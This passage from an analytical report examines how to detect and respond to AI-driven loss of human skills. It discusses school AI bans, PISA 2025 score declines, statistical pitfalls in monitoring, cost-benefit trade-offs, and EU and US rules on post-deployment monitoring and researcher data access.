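| Students covered | Nearly 600,000, up to 8th grade (about age 14) | About 378,000, in all grades |
| What the district restricts | All school software that gives students generative AI | Generative AI on district laptops and tablets |
| Main gaps | Exceptions for students with disabilities, multilingual learners and career programmes | Personal devices, unless students sign in with a district profile |
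| Other recent changes | Daily screen-time limits and a review of classroom technology | Screen-time limits adopted in June |
| Follow-up | A coalition will assess the impact and publish a report | A committee will recommend a policy |

This natural experiment has almost a million students losing access on a known date, but neither policy stops students from using a chatbot at home, where they do their homework. If unrestricted AI use lowered mathematics scores by 0.10 SD a year, a quarter of that use took place in school, and harm were proportional to use, ending the school use would prevent about 0.025 SD of that loss. Students might also use AI more at home to make up for the ban, which would reduce the difference further.

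Compliance in school is also uncertain. *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) describes a complete ban as very difficult because companies are building AI into so many of the digital tools students use. Days before term began, New York had still not made clear which tools its ban covered, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026).

Comparing students within each city won't help much. New York's older students, like its younger ones, have little access to AI in school. The city's pilot programmes can take at most 50,000 of the roughly 300,000 older students, some for only 15 or 20 minutes a week. In Los Angeles, the previous policy allowed only students aged 13 and over to use AI, so the ban should have changed little for younger children. They could serve as a comparison group, but their scores may follow a different trend because they are at a different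 stage of school.

An even bigger problem is that New York made several changes at once. It limited individual screen time to 30 minutes a day in grades 3 to 5 and 45 minutes in grades 6 to 8. Taitt reports in *No AI until high school* that the city also told principals in July to pause software purchases and barred teachers from using AI to grade work. If scores improve, the cause could be less AI, less screen time, different feedback from teachers, or some combination.

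Comparing New York with other cities could estimate the effect of the whole package, but hundreds of thousands of students wouldn't make the estimate precise, because New York is one district with one policy. If its average score normally moves by 0.03 SD a year relative to similar cities, nobody could distinguish an effect of 0.025 SD from normal variation.

Both districts plan to review their policies, though it isn't clear that either will measure the effect on learning. New York promised an assessment in its announcement but did not name a test or a comparison group. Los Angeles has software that can record how long students use each app on district devices. Those records would help measure exposure at school, but they would not cover home use or show what students had learned.

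The districts could learn more by ending the restrictions in stages. If they restored access in randomly chosen schools a year before the others, kept the screen-time limits everywhere and gave all students supervised tests, they could separate the effect of AI in school from the other changes. A longer ban would give slow effects more time to appear. In Chicago, school board candidates have been signing a pledge for a three-year moratorium, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026).

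### Age, calendar year and birth year

When no suitable comparison group exists today, researchers can compare current scores with scores from before AI spread. Any such comparison between generations has to deal with three possible influences: people's age, the calendar year of the test, and their year of birth. Age equals calendar year minus birth year, so it is impossible to change only one of the three:

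- Testing 30-year-olds in 2021 and again in 2031 keeps age constant, but the two groups differ in both test year and birth year.
- Testing 20-year-olds and 50-year-olds in 2026 keeps the year constant, but the groups differ in both age and birth year.
- Following the same people keeps birth year constant, but they get older as the years pass.

Combining the three designs doesn't solve the problem. A study could test adults of all ages every year for a decade and find that nobody's score changes over time, but that people score 0.02 SD lower for each year later they were born. People born later may have learned slightly less at school. Or everyone may gain 0.02 SD a year from experience and lose 0.02 SD a year because of AI. In that case, older people would score higher because they have more experience, and each person's score would stay the same because the gain and loss cancel out. Both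 explanations predict exactly the same scores, so testing more people wouldn't show which is right.

Researchers therefore have to make an assumption, such as that experience stops improving this skill after age 40. If that assumption is correct, steady scores among people over 40 would mean that AI was not causing a yearly loss.

This problem applies to steady trends. If scores suddenly began to fall at every age in 2023, something about that year would be the likely cause. But people adopted AI at different times, so a slow harm from it might bend the trend only slightly. The COVID-19 pandemic, which began less than three years before ChatGPT's release, could also have caused such a bend.

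### The latest PISA results

PISA 2025 has revived the question of whether AI is making students less able. Average scores in OECD countries fell by 28 points in reading and 22 in mathematics between 2015 and 2025 (OECD, 2026). Students of the age tested typically gain about 20 points in a year of school. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports that since 2022, reading has fallen by about 14 points and mathematics by 9, while science has not changed. The fall in reading since 2022 is roughly 0.15 SD, more than the 0.1 SD threshold in the debugging hypothesis.

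The timing of the score declines does not fit AI very well as a cause. Reading scores peaked around 2012, and about half of the decade's fall had happened by the 2022 PISA round. Chatbots became widely available only late that year. Mathematics scores held steady until 2018 and then dropped sharply, mostly before students had chatbots. Reading has fallen faster since 2022, which is consistent with some harm from AI, but science scores held up even though students can use chatbots for science homework too.

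The students also differ from earlier ones in ways unrelated to AI. PISA always tests 15-year-olds, so each test year involves students born in a different year. Those who took the 2025 test were born around 2009 and were 10 or 11 when the pandemic began. Their lower scores could be due to something that happened after 2022 or to a problem that began in primary school.

The OECD discusses many possible causes of the fall in reading. Teachers in 2024 reported spending 16% of class time keeping order, up from 13% in 2018. The share of fourth-graders absent at least once every two weeks rose from 10.7% in 2019 to 14.8% in 2023. Students also read less for pleasure and spend more time on social media and games. The pandemic probably mattered, but the length of school closures doesn't explain the pattern. Schools closed for around 20 weeks in both Colombia and Costa Rica. Reading scores later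 fell by 9 points in Colombia but did not change significantly in Costa Rica. Sweden had no closures in the same period, yet its scores fell by 21 points.

Lower effort could explain some of the decline. The share of students who answered simple reading questions quickly and wrongly rose from almost 7% in 2018 to 11% in 2025, and students in most countries said they tried less hard on the test. Tiredness during the test does not seem to be the reason. The OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles* shows that reading often declined even more among students who took the reading test first, when they were fresh. As in the experiments described earlier, lower PISA scores could therefore reflect lost skill, reduced persistence or both.

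PISA's questions about AI can't settle the matter because they rely on students' own reports of their use from a single survey. An expert commenting in Science Media Centre Spain's *Interpreting the results of the PISA 2025 report* makes the same point about technology in general and calls PISA a good source of questions for more detailed research.

Researchers could follow Rose and compare whole populations. Few students can have used chatbots before late 2022, so a country's level of use in 2025 is close to its total increase since the previous PISA round. Researchers could check whether scores fell more in countries where students use AI more, and whether those countries' scores were already falling faster before 2022.

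Comparisons between countries can be misleading, as PISA's results on mobile phones show. Countries where more schools ban phones tend to have lower science scores, but the OECD suggests that countries with weak results may be more likely to introduce bans. Between 2022 and 2025, increases in bans were not associated with changes in average science or reading scores. Even if scores fell more in countries with more AI use, PISA could not show whether the students who used AI most were the ones who fell behind, because it tests different students each time.

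## Deciding what a signal warrants and who should act

The fall in PISA reading scores had many possible causes besides AI, and a monitoring team that tracks dozens of skills will keep finding smaller falls whose causes are just as unclear. The team needs a procedure for deciding which ones to treat as real, and someone needs the authority and the data to respond.

### Most first signals may be false

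Suppose a team monitors 200 outcomes, such as ten skills in each of 20 groups of users, and AI has made five of those outcomes worse. Each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real harm and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no harm. The team can expect to detect 0.8 × 5 = 4 real harms and to get 0.05 × 195, or about 10, false alarms, so only about 29% of its signals would be real. If AI had made 50 outcomes worse, about 84% would be real. Checking the data every month without correcting for repeated looks would add more false alarms.

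A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss most of the real harms. If the team divided the 5% equally among the 200 tests, it would almost never get a false alarm, but each test's chance of detecting a real harm would drop from 80% to about 16%, so the team would find, on average, fewer than one of the five harms. For systems with many monitors, Dolin and colleagues instead point to methods that control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of signals that are false. A team can set this rate at, say, 20% and accept that investigating about one signal in five will waste its time.

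Another option is to retest only the 14 outcomes that gave a signal, using new people. With the same power and error rate, about 3.2 of the four real harms and 0.5 of the ten false ones would give a signal again, so 87% of the remaining signals would be real. The second study also gives a less biased estimate of each loss, because the outcomes that gave a signal in the first study did so partly by luck. But replication reduces only chance errors. If employers had cut training for the people in both studies, both would show the same misleading decline.

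### From an alarm to a cause

The easiest step is to check the data. The team should find out whether the questions, the marking or the mix of people tested changed before the alarm, whether scores also fell on the anchor questions, and whether supervision lapsed at some sites.

The next check uses negative controls, as the swine flu vaccine study did, but here the controls are outcomes that AI use should not affect. Suppose programmers who delegate heavily have lost 0.10 SD more debugging skill than light delegators, with a standard error of 0.03. That loss is 3.3 standard errors from zero, which would be convincing if the comparison were unbiased. The team then repeats the comparison on 20 negative controls and estimates that bias alone produces an average loss of 0.04 SD, with an SD of 0.03 across outcomes. The corrected loss is 0.06 SD with a standard error of √(0.03² + 0.03²), or about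 0.042. This is only 1.4 standard errors from zero, too weak to support much action.

Good controls for skill are hard to find because a useful control has to share the suspected bias. Reaction time might show that heavy delegators are more tired, but it has little to do with programming ability, so it would not show that weaker programmers delegate more. Old test scores can show this, and delegation in 2026 can't have changed anyone's scores between 2018 and 2020. If today's heavy delegators were already falling behind then, at least some of the present gap has another cause.

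A finding that people who delegate more to AI lose more skill is weaker evidence of harm than it appears, because people who are already struggling may turn to AI more. Finding no such link doesn't rule out harm from AI either, since errors in measuring use can hide a real one. Comparing types of task is more informative. If heavy delegators have become worse at the kinds of fault they hand over but not at the kinds they still fix themselves, tiredness, low ability or a cut in training can't easily explain the difference.

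If the signal survives, a randomised trial is the best next step. Researchers can ethically test a reduction in the suspected exposure, for example by giving a random half of programmers an assistant that offers a hint before a fix. A trial of AI-free practice would show whether that remedy works, but it would be less informative about the cause, because practice improves most people's scores whether or not AI has harmed them.

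These checks take time, and in the running example programmers lose 0.06 SD a year, so two years of checking would mean a further loss of 0.12 SD. It makes sense to start with cheap, reversible measures during the investigation and to decide beforehand who will take them. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework in use at Stanford Health Care in which each monitoring plan specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must act if it changes, and what that person should do. The framework covers whether a system runs reliably, whether it stays accurate, and whether it still benefits clinicians and patients. A test of clinicians' unaided skill would fit under the last of these. Keyes and colleagues warn that monitoring is costly for hospitals with few resources, and that departments may disagree about what counts as success.

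### Weighing a loss against the benefits

An AI assistant may be worth keeping even after monitoring confirms that it erodes skill. Suppose programmers fix 70 of every 100 faults without AI and 95 with it. After years of use they could fix only 65 unaided, and the assistant is unavailable 1% of the time. Compared with never having used it, they fix 25 more faults per hundred while it is available and five fewer during outages. On these invented numbers, having the assistant is better unless an unfixed fault during an outage does about 500 times as much damage as one at any other time.

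The employer's third option is to keep the assistant but have workers do some work without it to stay in practice. If doing 5% of ordinary work without AI preserved the whole skill, it would add about 1.2 faults per hundred in normal times and prevent five per hundred during outages. The practice would then be worthwhile if a fault during an outage were more than about 25 times as damaging as one in normal times, which may be true in a hospital but probably isn't in an online shop.

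People need the skill during outages, and they also need it to notice when the AI is wrong. In the earlier example, 3.2% of the finished work done with the newer AI was faulty. If the programmer had still caught 60% of the AI's failures instead of 20%, only 1.6% would have been faulty, so the loss of skill doubled the error rate.

Letting some skills go can be reasonable. Practice takes time that people could spend on something they value more, and few people regret being unable to do long division quickly. An adult who prefers to delegate a task and accepts the consequences is making an ordinary choice about how to live. If officials overrode that choice whenever a test score fell, they would be putting test performance ahead of what the person wants.

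The objection is that many users never made such a choice. The Turkish students with the ordinary chatbot, for example, did not notice that they had learned less. Employees may have to use AI to meet their targets, and a child can't judge which skills will matter at 30. Individual choices can also add up to a collective problem. One programmer can safely forget how to debug while colleagues still know how, but if they all reason the same way, nobody will be left who can check the AI's work.

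Both arguments have merit, and which is stronger depends on the case. A loss is best left to the individual if they know roughly how large it is, could regain the skill with practice, and don't put others at risk by lacking it. An experienced writer who has forgotten spelling rules probably meets all three conditions, while a trainee radiologist who has never learned to read a scan alone meets none.

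### Matching the response to the evidence

The table suggests how a response could grow with the evidence.

| Evidence | Possible response | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm, unchecked | Investigate and issue no public warning | Monitoring team |
| Alarm survives data checks and negative controls | Tell users what is known; offer a hint-first setting | Provider, employer |
| Task-specific pattern, found again in a second group | Make hints the default for learners; protect time for AI-free practice | Provider, school, employer |
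| Trial confirms a lasting loss of a skill that others depend on | Require practice and periodic unaided tests; restrict full answers in training | Professional body, regulator |

Early measures are easy to introduce, but users can ignore them. The feedback that Maier and colleagues tested, for instance, only modestly reduced how often people took full answers. Hint-first designs have somewhat better support from the Turkish school's hint-giving tutor, but users can press for more help or switch to a less demanding product. AI-free practice has the simplest rationale, because lack of practice is the suspected cause of erosion, but none of the studies described so far has tested how much practice is enough.

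Restrictions require the most evidence because they also take away the benefits. New York and Los Angeles restricted students' use with far less evidence of lasting harm than the table's last row requires. Requiring less evidence is defensible for children, who are still learning basic skills and may find them harder to learn later, but it makes measuring the effects of the restrictions more important.

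*From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026) argues for the strongest kind of response, though for a different product, AI companion bots. The brief proposes that companies should have to prove these bots safe before selling them, as drug makers do, and that regulators should be able to recall bots already on the market until their makers redesign them. Most recalls in other industries are voluntary, and Bernstein argues that the power to order one changes companies' behaviour even if regulators rarely use it. Bernstein relies heavily on severe harms such as suicide and self-harm. The brief also describes "social deskilling", in which adults gradually lose social skills as bots replace human relationships, but only as a risk.

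A recall for skill erosion would be hard to justify now, because no one has set a standard that a redesigned product would have to meet. But Bernstein's point about competition still applies, since a company that makes its assistant give hints first may lose customers to a rival that gives answers immediately. If the evidence ever supported such a design, a rule for all providers would work better than relying on each company's goodwill.

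### Who holds the evidence

AI providers have usage logs, while schools, employers and health services have exam results, work records and patient outcomes. Neither side can estimate the effect of AI on skill without the other's data, and both have reasons to avoid finding a harm. A provider could lose customers. An employer that has cut staff because of AI, or a school system that has promoted its use, would have to defend that decision. *The Watchtower Imperative*, the proposal for monitoring by age group discussed earlier, argues that companies are especially likely to neglect harms that "surface slowly and attribute poorly".

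Outside researchers can also have conflicts of interest if they depend on a company for data or funding. The company can influence their results without censoring them, because it can end the partnership. The safeguards are fairly conventional: the researchers publish their analysis plan in advance, disclose their funding, and have a contractual right to publish whatever they find.

Linking chat histories to test scores raises serious privacy objections. Chat histories contain health worries and family arguments as well as debugging requests. An employer that could see how much each programmer delegates to AI and how they score on tests might use this to decide whom to dismiss. Programmers who feared this would hide their AI use, making the data unreliable. Removing names is not enough, since the content of a conversation can identify its author.

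A safer arrangement has an independent body link usage data to test scores, so that neither the provider nor the school or employer sees the combined record. The provider reduces each consenting user's conversations to a few numbers, such as the monthly share of requests for a complete fix, and sends them to the independent body under a random code. The school or employer sends test scores under the same code. The independent body matches the two, lets approved researchers analyse them on its own computers, and releases only results for large groups. This doesn't solve the problem of people who refuse to take part, and somebody has to pay for the independent body without controlling it.

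### What the law requires now

*Article 72* of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance "throughout their lifetime", and to use the data to check that the systems still comply with the Act. High-risk systems include those that grade exams or select job applicants, and AI that serves as a safety part in certain regulated products. This duty might cover slow harms from such systems, but it normally doesn't apply to a general chatbot or coding assistant.

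The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July, postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set requirements for them. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as exam grading and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponement does not mention the monitoring duty in Article 72, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* lists that duty as in force since 2 August 2026. But providers can hardly check compliance with requirements that don't yet apply, so the duty will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt until their makers significantly change the design.

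Even when it applies in full, Article 72 does not require anyone to measure what users can do without AI. According to the European Commission's *Recital 155*, the purpose of monitoring is to let providers improve their systems and correct faults in time. But the requirements for high-risk systems include effective human oversight, and a doctor or examiner who can no longer recognise the system's mistakes can't oversee it effectively. A provider could therefore treat overseers' unaided skill as part of compliance. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans, which could mention tests of that skill.

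The *Digital Services Act* (2022), the EU's law on online platforms, offers a more promising route to the data. It requires very large platforms and search engines to assess systemic risks at least once a year, including risks from how people use the service. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, which gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*).

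Designation also opens OpenAI's non-public data to vetted researchers. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) set out the conditions. Researchers must belong to a research institution, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. They apply to a national regulator, which has 80 working days to respond but can extend the deadline. If the regulator approves the application, it decides how they get access, and may require them to work in a secure environment that no data leaves. A company can't refuse simply because the data are commercially sensitive.

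Research under this rule must concern a systemic risk. The listed risks include harm to minors, public health, and mental well-being, but not loss of skill. A study of whether ChatGPT stops teenagers from learning mathematics could plausibly qualify as research on harm to minors, but it would be harder to argue that a study of experienced programmers qualifies.

The rule may also not cover the conversations that matter most. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. Much ordinary chat, such as a request to fix some code, involves no web search. They see a case for treating chat as a "related system" that OpenAI must include in its risk assessment, but the Commission has not settled the question.

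Experience with other platforms suggests that access will be slow. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by 20 May 2026, nearly seven months after the process opened, and that none had received any data. One team applied for TikTok data on the first day and was rejected almost four months later. The DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) reports that the application failed on five of seven counts, including proof of independence from commercial interests and of data security. Even a successful request would supply only one company's data. The researchers would still need test scores from schools or employers, and a lawful way to match them to that data.

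Monitoring can be thin even in a regulated field such as medical AI in the United States. Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Some companies may have unpublished plans, and those with plans may not follow them. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covered clearances up to July 2023, only 6.1% of devices had reported safety risks. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found that the FDA's database of adverse events misses the most important risks of AI devices, such as training data that don't represent the patients. It recommends surveillance that doesn't depend on reports of individual events, which detecting skill erosion would also require. But a plan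 to monitor a device's accuracy would not reveal whether doctors had lost skill, so the share of tools with monitoring for that is probably well below 9%.

### Two proposals for outside assessment

*The Watchtower Imperative*, from October 2026, proposes that external bodies monitor AI according to users' stage of life. It sets out a grid of risks based on six life stages and five factors that make people more vulnerable, such as whether they are still learning the skill they hand over. For people aged 18 to 25, it recommends tracking the "trajectory of unaided task performance", and it recommends similar tracking for adults up to 64. Few other monitoring proposals name the right outcome so directly. The paper presents the idea that AI displaces skills during learning as a hypothesis to test, and reports that existing research on offloading covers adults who already have the skill.

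In the framework's first tier, simulated users probe the AI system for failures. In the second, experts such as child psychologists investigate the findings. The third tier monitors real use and is the only one that could detect skill erosion, since simulated users have no skills to lose. The paper leaves the tests for standards bodies to develop and does not explain how an outside monitor would obtain people's scores.

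Its rules for raising an alarm are also inconsistent. Findings go to regulators according to severity, so one grave incident counts for more than many minor ones. Applied strictly, this would filter out a loss of 0.1 SD in 100 million people. Elsewhere the paper recommends that regulators add up low-severity signals to catch accumulating harm. That is the right principle for skill erosion, and the rules for raising an alarm should follow it too.

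Under the framework proposed by Casey Williams and Jennifer Scurrell, monitors could not depend financially on the companies they assess, and would have to be accredited and to report their findings. Williams and Scurrell also suggest rotating evaluators and protecting whistleblowers, and acknowledge that audits can turn into paperwork that reassures people without making anything safer. Both were members of OpenAI's network of outside testers, and they declare no financial interests that bear on their argument.

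Estonia's risk assessment, published in September 2026, covers AI Leap, an existing schools programme. A team led by the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics worked on the assessment from January to June, studying documents and interviewing key people in the programme. According to AI Leap, the team identified 12 risks to education, society, and technology and governance. For each risk, it listed existing and additional safeguards and said who should carry them out. The assessment is therefore more practical than the Watchtower framework, which has yet to be tried.

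The 12 risks do not include loss of skill, and the closest is that the learning app may not sufficiently support the goals of Estonian education. That risk would cover a student no longer learning to solve equations, but it would also cover many other problems, and experts judged the risks without measuring what students could do. The central recommendation is to evaluate the programme by whether it serves educational goals, including students' deep learning. A press release from the programme, published in Õpetajate Leht as *Tartu ülikooli eetikakeskuse töörühma analüüs toob esile tehisaru peamised riskid hariduses* (2026), adds that the programme's actual effect on learning should be assessed regularly.

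AI Leap calls the assessment independent, but its own foundation commissioned it, and other researchers at the same university are studying the student cohort with OpenAI. These ties don't make the findings wrong, and the team did publish risks that are awkward for the programme, including dependence on a foreign supplier whose model may convey values that conflict with the state's. The assessment would still fall short of the Watchtower standard of financial independence.

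Estonia is better placed than most countries to combine the two approaches. Its schools have test results, its programme has chat records, and its risk assessment already assigns responsibilities. Estonia could add loss of unaided skill to that assessment as a thirteenth risk, with a supervised test, a threshold for action and a named person who must respond. An outside body that neither AI Leap nor OpenAI pays could run the test.
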